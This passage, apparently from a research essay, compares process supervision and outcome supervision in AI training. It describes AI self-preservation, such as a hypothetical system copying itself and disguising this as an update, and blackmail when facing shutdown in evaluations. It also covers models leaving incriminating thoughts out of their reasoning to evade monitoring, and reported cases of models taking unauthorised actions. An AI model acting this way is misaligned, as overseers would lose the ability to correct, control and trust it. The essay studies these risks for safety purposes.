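3. The system's own expectations about the future therefore correlate with its training signal, and it can learn to prefer the futures that go with approval.
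4. As long as this preference leads to proposals that overseers approve, training strengthens it.
5. In an unfamiliar situation, the preferred future may require something that overseers would reject.

Suppose a system that helps engineers design cheaper lidar has learned to prefer futures in which cheap lidar gets built. For months, this preference leads it to propose sensible engineering. Then it learns that the company may cancel the project, and realizes it could continue the work by copying itself to a rented computer. No overseer would knowingly approve that, but the system might disguise the proposal as a routine software update.

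One reply is that training would correct any system that gave up approval now for a benefit later. Byrnes concedes this for cases that come up in training. But he worries about a system that has never had a reason to make that trade and then succeeds the first time it tries, when it would be too late to correct it.

Ngo and Shah disagreed about much of the case for approval in advance, but they agreed that myopic training need not produce short-sighted thinking. Shah thought it wasn't particularly likely to do so in a generally intelligent system, and he didn't count short-sighted thinking as a major benefit of the method. MONA's theorem about control incentives is compatible with this view because it is about what training rewards, not what the trained system later pursues.

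Byrnes's argument applies only if the system does substantial thinking between judgements. If each step allowed very little hidden processing, he would stop worrying about a sudden betrayal, but he would doubt that the system could do much useful work. Grading written reasoning seems to fall under this exception because it scores every line. But the exception applies less as models do more processing before they write anything. GPT-6 Astra is one example, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

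### How likely is a dangerous goal?

Karnofsky agreed that goal misgeneralisation could still cause trouble under approval in advance, but he thought this was noticeably less likely than trouble from training that directly rewards unintended outcomes. Outcome training can strengthen a harmful habit every time the habit succeeds. Under approval in advance, a dangerous preference has to arise as a by-product and survive without ever losing the system much approval.

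Karnofsky also suggested that misleading proxies, such as running to the right in the coin game, may be less of a problem when overseers judge steps than when they reward outcomes. Byrnes thought this was possible, but replied that it would show only that outcome supervision is even worse than process supervision. That comparison matters to a developer choosing between the two, but it is no reason to expect the resulting system to have safe goals.

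Their disagreement depends partly on how future AI will learn. Byrnes assumes it will use a kind of reinforcement learning that he compares to how a human brain learns over a lifetime. Such a system learns a model of the world and uses it to plan. Its critic learns to predict how much reward a situation will bring, and its actor learns to choose accordingly. He expects the critic to follow a rule of "finders keepers", which means that if several ways of valuing situations fit the past rewards equally well, the system tends to keep the first one it finds. A preference for cheap lidar could then persist just because the system acquired it early.

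Byrnes is more optimistic about systems that learn almost entirely by imitating human text, with very little reinforcement learning. He expects them to plan only in ways, and for ends, typical of people, which would exclude a coup against humanity. However, he is highly sceptical that such training could produce an AI powerful enough to transform the world. He also says readers who expect a different kind of AI may reasonably reach a different conclusion.

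Ideally, measurement would settle some of this. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, Apollo Research (2026) describes a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and observes that the discussion currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments. The exchange between Byrnes and Karnofsky was also qualitative, and neither quantified how often a preference for later events would arise or how strongly training would select for it.

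### Do models learn the reasons or only the responses?

Today's language models first learn by imitating text, and developers then apply a growing amount of reinforcement learning, so the models fit neither of Byrnes's pictures. The best evidence on how training that includes good reasons affects them comes from Anthropic.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested models in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a company is about to shut the model down, and the model learns that the employee responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In two others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

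The team first generated about 10,000 examples of Claude behaving well in similar dilemmas and trained the model to imitate them, but this helped surprisingly little. They then generated new examples with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to be open about uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training. Claude behaved well in both sets, but in the second it more often reasoned about its ethics and values.

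| Training examples | Tokens of text | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. These examples are the most informative because they were the least like the tests. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Most of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of unethical choices was 19%.

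Training on documents also helped. Kutasov and colleagues cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which didn't specifically concern blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that training on reasons can change a model's choices in situations that the training didn't cover. But the method differs from step grading, because the models imitated complete replies and nobody scored individual lines. A grader who looked only for errors might have given full marks both to the examples that cut the rate to 15% and to those that cut it to 3%. The results therefore support grading the quality of the reasons, not just their correctness.

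It is less clear whether the training changed the model's goals or taught it to play a character with good ones. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers about their own beliefs than about Claude's. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't fully identify with the character.

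Seven months later, Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was more pessimistic. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved results on the tests but not on separate audits. Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on the advice examples worked better, but the team found them after trying many versions of the data, so the test score may be partly luck. This is less worrying because the advice examples also led to a good result on the broader assessment.

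Real incidents also suggest that these methods have limits. Anthropic has used them in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

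The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, and they might have behaved worse without the training. Still, motivated reasoning is a problem for process supervision, because a model that reasons towards a conclusion it already favours may produce a justification that graders approve.

### A training target or a source of evidence?

Training a model on its written reasoning can make that reasoning less useful for finding out what the model is doing. Suppose the medical assistant writes, "The user wants this drug, so I need a reason to recommend it." A reader can see that the assistant is giving in to the user. If a grader marks the line down, the assistant may stop giving in to users, or it may just stop writing such lines. Its reasoning would look clean either way. According to OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT stands for chain of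 thought), penalising unwanted reasoning text can make a model's reasoning less informative.

A developer stands to lose the ability to find flawed assistants by reading their reasoning. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 assistants have learned to recommend whatever the user asks for, and 80 of those admit it in their reasoning. Discarding those 80 reduces the share of flawed assistants from 10% to 2.2% (20 of the remaining 920).

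A second developer penalises the admissions during training. This cures 50 of the flawed assistants and teaches 48 of the other 50 to stop admitting the flaw. After discarding the two that still admit it, this developer has 998 assistants left, of which 48 (4.8%) are flawed. The training halved the number of flawed assistants, but the second developer still ended up with more than twice the first developer's share of them. If the training had cured 90 of the 100, it would have been the better choice. The second developer can't tell from the reasoning whether the training cured 50 or 90, because it also changed what the assistants write.

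OpenAI once promoted process supervision partly because it trains models to write reasoning that people endorse. It now has a policy against directly grading the chain of thought when training reasoning models. OpenAI says that it wants to be able to monitor this text for as long as possible, and that a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning might leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves.

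OpenAI's policy against grading reasoning has been hard to follow. A new automated check revealed that the company had accidentally graded reasoning while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability (how easily an observer can detect things like harmful intentions), but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept the policy and said it was working on better safeguards.

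The nonprofit Redwood Research examined this evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with OpenAI, but also described how a harmful effect could go undetected. The graders that saw the reasoning scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those, or about 15 in every million training attempts, and got a lower reward each time. The model might then learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in OpenAI's measure of monitorability.

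Redwood Research put the chance that the training had suppressed evidence of this kind at perhaps 3%. It also thought the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. The greater harm would be that developers missed an early sign of a bad goal and then passed the problem on to later models trained on this model's output.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company reported exposing about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, an error that affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected a much smaller number of training episodes for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

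A model's written reasoning can become uninformative even if it isn't graded. Rewards for final answers can also change that reasoning, and a model trained on an older model's output may inherit uninformative reasoning from it. Redwood Research therefore warns against focusing too much on the grading of reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains. Models that predict text better before reinforcement learning can also do more without writing out their reasoning. The researchers call these imperfect indicators but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor.

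If written reasoning eventually stops being useful as evidence of what a model is thinking, developers may have less to lose by grading it. Until then, outsiders need to know how informative the reasoning is. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-authors asked developers to report this, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

The conflict is worst when overseers grade the reasoning itself, because they reward the same text that developers want to use as evidence. Approval in advance can avoid this, because the overseer can grade the proposal without grading the private reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on explanations addressed to users, with the private reasoning trace switched off, and their experiments suggest that this can also reduce the conflict. But neither approach fully protects the private reasoning if rewards for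 the final answer affect it.

Lindsey argues that inspecting a model's internal activity directly becomes more urgent as written evidence declines. Byrnes would go further and intervene on a system's motivations, and he doesn't see how process supervision makes that easier. If developers trained models against readings of their internal activity, they would face the same conflict, because a model might learn to change the readings without changing its goals.

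### What approved steps reveal about goals

Suppose overseers carefully audit 3,000 randomly chosen proposals and find none unacceptable. If 0.1% of all proposals were unacceptable, they would find none only about 5% of the time, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. They can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, provided they can recognise an unacceptable proposal and future proposals come from the same kinds of situation.

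The audit is also evidence against any goal that would often have led to unacceptable proposals in those situations, but it can't distinguish between goals that would have led to the same 3,000 proposals. A system that cares about patients and one that cares about approval could both pass, and so could the lidar system before it heard that the project might end.

To tell such goals apart, developers need situations where the goals lead to different actions. In the coin game, they could move the coin. For the medical assistant, they could choose a case where its grader is wrong about a drug, and see whether it recommends what would help the patient or what the grader expects. They could also give copies of a model contrasting beliefs about what earns reward, an idea that Højmark and colleagues use to measure reward-seeking. If the copies' behaviour follows those beliefs, the model is probably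 pursuing reward. Each test can distinguish only between goals that its designers have thought of, and a system that has learned to model its auditors may recognise the test.

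## Can a system trained this way exceed what its supervisors understand?

Training a system on approved steps might limit what it learns to do, even if it gave the system good goals. Training strengthens the steps that the overseer scores above the alternatives. If the overseer can't see why the best step is good, it gets a low score and the system learns to avoid it. Critics conclude that the system can't become more capable than the overseer's understanding allows.

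Suppose a system that helps engineers make cheaper lidar can propose one of three changes. (The numbers are invented.)

| Proposed change | Overseer's forecast of the saving per unit | Actual saving per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate a bulk price for the current laser | $40 | $40 |
| Replace two lenses with one moulded lens | $60 | $55 |
| Change the laser's pulse pattern so that a cheaper detector works | $20 | $90 |

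A system that imitates the overseer proposes the bulk price, the only option the overseer would have thought of. Approval in advance selects the lens because it has the highest forecast. Outcome training selects the pulse pattern after the system has tried it and someone has measured the saving. The ceiling costs the company $35 a unit.

The forecast for the lens was also wrong, but this did no harm because training depends only on how the overseer ranks the steps. The overseer therefore only has to understand a step well enough to rank it first. If a colleague persuaded the overseer that the pulse pattern would save $61, training would select it, even though the forecast would still be $29 too low.

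Whether process supervision limits a system to what its supervisors understand depends on how they grade its reasoning. If they mark only errors, an unusual but valid step scores the same as a conventional one, so training neither favours nor suppresses it. The limit appears when graders also judge whether a step is a good idea, or when they mistake unfamiliar steps for wrong ones.

### Move 37

The standard example is Move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes quotes expert commentators who said that their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing like AlphaGo. If those experts had approved or rejected each move in advance,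 training would have made moves like this one rarer. Farquhar and colleagues concede that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, their version of approval in advance, because the foresight behind it surprised people.

Farquhar and colleagues add that Move 37 was good only because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. When the reward may be flawed, a strategy that nobody understands could be a brilliant discovery or a bad strategy that scores well because it leads to situations the reward's designers never considered. Farquhar and colleagues don't assume that people can tell which it is, or even notice that they need to.

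The lidar example has the same ambiguity. Suppose the $90 comes from a test bench that doesn't measure eye safety, and the new pulse pattern might be dangerous. Outcome training selects the pattern and approval in advance selects the lens, whether or not the pattern is safe. If a dangerous pattern would cost the company $200 a unit in recalls, the pattern is the better choice only if the chance that it is safe exceeds about 88%, because 0.88 × 90 − 0.12 × 200 ≈ 55. An overseer who can't see why the pattern works has little basis for that much confidence.

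### Bolts, laser standards and the absent-minded boss

Byrnes argues that the ceiling would hinder ordinary work as well as flashes of brilliance, which are rare and which many useful systems could do without. He asks readers to imagine an employee who, whenever they write an email, believes that the world will end just before they press Send and that their boss will then judge them on that email alone. Unlike even a lazy employee, this one doesn't care at all about next week's meeting with the boss, so the project moves forward only if the boss can tell from each email what would move it forward.

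Supervisors often can't tell which steps are useful, because they haven't been doing the work. Suppose a system that is designing an aeroplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but to see why, a supervisor would need to know a great deal about metallurgy and about this particular design. To train the system to ask it, the supervisor must be able to pick it out from 1,000 or 1,000,000 similar proposals as the only one that helps, not just find it reasonable.

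An auditor must be very accurate when useful proposals are rare. Suppose the auditor can reject 99% of useless proposals. If one proposal in 1,000 is useful, about ten useless ones will look as good as the useful one. If only one in a million is useful, about 10,000 will. The auditor could learn more about the project first, but Byrnes expects the system to do much worse than the boss would alone unless each audit comes close to redoing a large part of the project.

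Byrnes thinks gathering information would be harder still. Suppose the lidar system writes that it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses, and proposes buying the official safety standard for $225. The purchase is worthwhile if the system really is unsure, but it may already know the answer from something else it has read. The auditor can check whether they would be unsure themselves, but that is a poor guide because the system knows the project better, while the auditor has a lifetime of experience and more time to think about this one step. Training therefore rewards purchases that an auditor would expect to be informative, rather than those that resolve the system's own confusion. He notes that developers could reward honest reports of uncertainty if they could read the system's uncertainty from its internal activity, but he assumes they can't.

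These arguments are about a system whose choices depend entirely on how the next audit will go. Language models start out with habits learned from human text, and some of those habits can survive training, as the habit of writing varied tests did in the MONA programming experiment. A model that already tends to ask suppliers sensible questions may keep asking them, as long as auditors don't mark the questions down. In his 2023 essay, Byrnes thought process supervision might not make the systems of the time less capable, and might even help them. He expected it to greatly reduce the capability of systems able to transform the world, though he worried that his complaints had good answers he hadn't found.

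### Four possible ceilings

How much the objection matters depends on where the limit is. People who argue about "what supervisors understand" may mean any of four limits.

| Limit | What training can reinforce | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| What a person would think of | Steps like the overseer's own | Any idea the overseer wouldn't have had |
| What a person can recognise as good | New ideas whose merits are clear once someone proposes them | Move 37 |
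| What a person can recognise with AI help | Ideas that an assistant can test, explain or defend | Ideas whose merits no assistant can find or convey |
| What a trusted checker can verify | Steps that nobody understands, if they pass the check | Anything that nobody can state precisely enough to check |

Imitation can't get past the lowest of these, but approval in advance can. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA can improve on an expert. Suppose the overseer forecasts, for each possible action, how well things would go if the expert took over afterwards. An agent that always takes the action with the highest total of immediate reward and forecast does at least as well as the expert, because the expert's own choice is one of the options. Whenever another option has a higher total, the agent does better. But the proof requires accurate forecasts, and the overseer in the lidar example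 didn't have one for the pulse pattern.

A system can also do superhuman work without taking any step that would surprise its overseer. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, mentions two projects that turned known proofs into a form that a computer can check line by line. People spent about 20 work-years writing about 500,000 lines for the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. At the earlier pace, that would have taken people 520 work-years. This overstates the difference, because AI-written proofs tend to be long. In another project Hales describes, pruning cut one from 500,000 lines to 200,000. But even a tenth of the difference would be far beyond any person, and the mathematical argument was already known.

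Speed helps much less when the hard part is choosing what to do. Making a move in Go only takes putting a stone on the board. Move 37 was remarkable because of where AlphaGo chose to play, and an overseer who can't rank the options gains little from a system that proposes them faster.

### Can the overseer keep up?

In his 2020 exchange with Shah, Ngo asked how anyone could supervise a task like Go to a superhuman level without judging outcomes. Shah hoped to keep the overseer ahead of the system with two methods, debate and amplification. In debate, the judge and one debater together act as the overseer for the other debater. In amplification, a person works through a question with the help of many copies of a model. Such an overseer would be too slow for everyday work, so it would train a faster system to do that work. That system could surpass any unaided person and could even find strategies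 nobody had thought of, provided the overseer would have found them given enough time.

In the lidar example, an assistant might simulate the cheaper detector and show the overseer that it works with the new pulse pattern. The demonstration only has to raise the forecast from $20 to above $60. Help of this kind has a mixed record so far. Shi and colleagues' raters became barely more accurate with it, and debaters can build arguments whose flaws nobody can find.

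The assistant also has to learn its judgement. To show a panel of Go experts why Move 37 was good, it would have to be an exceptional Go player, and the best Go programs became exceptional by learning from wins and losses. If developers train the assistant on outcomes, part of the system's foresight still comes from outcome training. This is harmless in Go, but in a business it could bring back the problems of outcome supervision.

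Shah accepted that a system meant to surpass even its strengthened overseer would have to generalise, that is, to do well in ways its training never scored. He didn't expect approval in advance to be much better than ordinary reinforcement learning at producing the right kind of generalisation.

### Teaching chess to grandmasters

Supervisors can also come to understand more by learning from the machine. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the line of play it chose from worse lines it had considered. They kept a pattern, which they called a concept, only if examples of it improved the play of an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and it fitted AlphaZero's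 games better than it fitted games between people.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
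| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

One chess puzzle shows why it would be hard to supervise AlphaZero one move at a time. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked its opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could later sacrifice its queen, the most valuable piece, and gain an advantage. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game, yet the bishop's detour looks like a wasted move when judged on its own.

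Four players are too few for firm conclusions, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The test on the weaker version removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and the grandmasters saw only a few of those that remained.

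Still, the result is encouraging for process supervision, because an overseer who has studied such games could approve a similar move in a new game without waiting for its outcome. But AlphaZero first had to discover the ideas through outcome training, in a game with a perfect measure of success. The grandmasters could also trust AlphaZero because chess programs have long been stronger than people. A system that taught officials about economic policy would be harder to trust, and it would shape the standards they used to judge it.

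### A proof that nobody had read

At the highest of the four limits, people don't have to understand a step at all. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every inference, instead of an ordinary paper. At ten seconds a line, reading them would take one person about 24 years of full-time work. Written versions weren't a practical alternative, because they ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked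 in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

People could be confident in the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code by 21 November. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which also found no errors.

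A proof written for people was received very differently. On the same day as Alpöge's release, another mathematician announced a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours, and Williams wrote four days later that mathematicians were still working through it.

Understanding the AI's proof is taking much longer than checking it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It explains how the hypothesis would follow from thirteen simpler claims, but doesn't yet prove any of them outright and relies on the Lean code for much of the rest.

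So people can sometimes safely accept a proof they can't follow. But grading single steps would not have been enough to find this proof. Lean accepts any valid line, however pointless, so checking lines one at a time doesn't train a system to prefer a brilliant idea to a dull one. A brilliant line stands out because it helps to complete a proof of the right theorem. Training a system to complete Lean proofs is an unusual kind of outcome supervision, because the outcome counts as a success only if every step is valid.

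### What other subjects lack

Computer checking works for theorems partly because people have to read very little. They can skip the proof if they read the statement and the definitions it uses. Even this can go wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, whereas Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this version, but it can't warn anyone about a statement that is true and beside the point. In October 2026 OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers, and for around 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.)

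For harder subjects, the statement can be long. An AI system recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry, in Lean. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reported that nobody was known to have claimed to have checked all the important ones.

People also need a checker that a capable system can't fool. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how AI agents found flaws in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. In response, Lean's developers added more kernels, including one that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. They could do this because Lean's logic has exact rules, so whether a kernel implements them correctly has a definite answer.

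Policy has no such rules. A government might want to reduce poverty without discouraging work, but it can't write that aim as a Lean statement without first deciding what counts as poverty, how much discouragement is too much and whose interests matter most. A computer could then confirm that a policy achieves the aim in some model of the economy, but not that the model is right. An official would have to judge that, and might reject a better model because it was unfamiliar.

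In research, the difficulty is that nobody can define a promising direction in advance. A computer can check a proof at the end of a research programme, but not the decision to spend three years on one approach instead of another. Alpöge's experience is some evidence that people and AI can share this work. Torres cites a report that Alpöge repeatedly guided Claude over months, so the work involved expert judgement about where to look as well as a final check.

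Actions in the world add a further problem, because testing them can have effects outside the computer, while checking a proof has none. The Lean communities ran their checkers on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original code was malicious. No such copy exists for testing how a company's customers will respond to an email. A simulation can help, but someone has to decide whether it resembles the customers closely enough.

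Parts of these tasks can still reach the highest limit, because a program can check the arithmetic in a thirty-year forecast or prove that a pump's control software meets its specification. But for choosing the forecast model and the specification, the system can learn only what its overseers, with whatever help they have, can recognise as good.

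## Will competing developers choose process supervision?

A limit on capability matters more to a developer whose rivals don't accept the same limit. The competitive objection allows that process supervision may be safer, but doubts that anyone would keep paying for it. It runs as follows:

1. Process supervision makes a system less capable or more expensive to train.
2. A rival can avoid this cost by training on outcomes.
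3. Customers choose the more capable or cheaper system, partly because they can't see how developers trained it.
4. A developer that pays the cost loses business until it abandons the method or leaves the market.
5. Outcome training therefore spreads, even if every developer would prefer that all of them used the safer method.

An invented example shows how developers can end up with a result that none of them wants. Two developers share a market worth 100 points of profit. If they train the same way, they get 50 each. If only one trains on outcomes, its better product earns 70. But each developer that trains on outcomes also causes accidents, which cost both companies 10 points in lawsuits and lost trust. One developer's profit is then:

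| | Rival uses process supervision | Rival trains on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer uses process supervision | 50 | 20 |
| Developer trains on outcomes | 60 | 30 |

Each developer earns 10 points more by training on outcomes, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with 30 points, when they could have had 50 by using process supervision. This happens only because a developer that switches to outcome training gains 20 points of the market and loses 10 to accidents. If it gained fewer than 10, neither developer would have a reason to switch.

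### How large is the cost?

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes compared Team A, whose head insists on approval in advance, with a team whose head allows anything that makes the AI more powerful. He expected Team A to fall far behind once AI could transform the world, because its overseers' understanding would be limited. He called this disadvantage "potentially infinite", meaning that Team A's system might be unable to do anything significant.

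Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed that a huge amount of productivity is lost if a supervisor has to understand everything and is less capable than the system. Judging by results avoids that loss, but he called it a well-known way to lose control. He also pointed out that people already lose productivity this way when they manage one another, perhaps most of the potential productivity of many of the most capable people. Organisations often accept this because they think the alternative is worse. If so, the third premise is too strong, since institutions don't always choose capability over control. Byrnes replied that the comparison understates the problem, because he had never heard of a manager who supervised anyone in this way.

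OpenAI was more optimistic in 2023. It reported that process supervision had a negative "alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, at least in maths. It hoped this would encourage others to adopt the method. But it hadn't trained a solver on the step scores, and it said it didn't know how far the results would extend beyond maths. OpenAI was the first company to report a commercial advantage from process supervision, but it now avoids the best-known form because of a later policy against grading reasoning. Its stated reason for the policy is safety, not cost.

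### Why DeepSeek gave up on step graders

DeepSeek's reasons were more practical. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its reasoning model, lists three problems with process reward models (PRMs). It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't produce enough labels by hand. And a model trained against a PRM "inevitably" learns to game it, while retraining the PRM takes extra computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but thought the benefit was small compared with the extra computing power they need in large-scale training.

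This is important evidence for the first two premises because it comes from a developer that tried both approaches. With rewards only for correct answers and a required format, DeepSeek raised its model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, DeepSeek cautions that its failures with PRMs don't prove the approach can't work, and its paper gives no figures for those experiments. DeepSeek also avoided learned outcome graders on reasoning tasks because it feared the model would game them too. The main advantage of its outcome rewards was that a program could check the answers, and many tasks have no such program.

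For general requests, DeepSeek had to use learned graders of helpfulness and safety. It used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because the model might learn to game them with longer training. Outcome training is therefore less attractive when developers can't check outcomes automatically.

DeepSeek also accepted a small alignment tax. Its model sometimes mixed languages in its reasoning, so the company rewarded it for keeping to one. This slightly reduced performance but made the reasoning easier to read. Developers will apparently give up some capability for a benefit that users can see.

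The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes process rewards as harder to collect than outcome rewards and easier to game if designers specify them badly.

### Does outcome training need more data?

Step labels might still be worth buying if a model needed far fewer of them than outcome labels. But Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard assumptions, the amount of data needed differs by at most a polynomial factor in the length of the task, such as its square or cube, and not an exponential one. Researchers had long assumed that learning from outcomes was fundamentally harder.

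Their method starts with a fixed collection of solutions, each with only a total score. It fits a rule that assigns points to individual steps so that the points add up to the observed totals, then trains on those points as if someone had supplied them. For example, suppose a company knows only the total saving from each redesigned lidar unit. A new lens saved $30 with the old supplier and $50 with a new supplier. The new supplier therefore probably saves an extra $20, although nobody measured that directly.

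With high probability, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) ÷ n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of solutions, |R| is the number of candidate scoring rules, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, meaning how much more often the new policy takes an action in a given situation than the policy that produced the data did.

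Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each. The data come from random choices, while the new policy always takes the first option. The policy takes each of those actions twice as often as the data do, so C is 2 if earlier choices don't change the later situations. But it produces its full 20-step sequence about a million times as often. Earlier analyses of outcome supervision depended on the ratio for full sequences, but Jia and colleagues showed that the ratio for single steps is enough. If a rule overrates one step and underrates the next by the same amount, the errors cancel when those steps appear together, but not when they appear in other combinations.

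Ren and Xie (2026) found in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that when a solution's total reward is the sum of its step rewards, outcome supervision needs about H times as many solutions as process supervision, where H is the number of steps. A 20-step task would need about 20 times as many solutions, but each would need one label instead of 20, so the total number of labels is about the same. If a program can check results almost for free, outcome supervision is much cheaper.

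One limit of the theorem is that it applies only to data already collected, whereas a model in training often has to find good solutions for itself. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) found an efficient method for many such problems. But they also constructed a two-step problem in which outcome feedback requires exponentially more attempts than step feedback as the reward rule becomes more complex.

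The theorem also assumes that the total score is the sum of the step scores, but one bad step can invalidate a whole proof. Ren and Xie showed that when every step must succeed, the number of solutions needed to learn from outcomes can double with each additional step. Their bound for 20 steps is about 260,000 solutions. The problem is like a lock with 20 switches that opens only when all of them are in the right position. Someone told which switches were wrong could open it on the next try, but they would learn almost nothing from hearing only that it didn't open.

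Language models rarely start from random guesses, though. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, independently, about 12% of its attempts succeed, so outcome training has plenty of successes to reinforce. At 50% per step, only about one attempt in a million succeeds. Step labels therefore help most on tasks the model almost never completes.

Coverage is a bigger problem for written reasoning. If the "situation" is all the text so far, two solutions share a situation only when their text up to that point is identical. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes about as large as the coverage number for complete sequences, which can grow exponentially with length. This makes the theorem much less reassuring, though it doesn't show that step labels would solve the problem, because guarantees for process supervision also depend on coverage. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*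 (2025) adds a related limit on computation, which is that a method that can only sample from a base model and score finished outputs may need to score a number of outputs proportional to the coverage of complete sequences.

The theorem's most important omission for safety is the possibility that the outcome measure is wrong. The theorem helps explain why outcome training is commercially attractive, but it doesn't show whether the result is safe.

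### When customers want the reasoning

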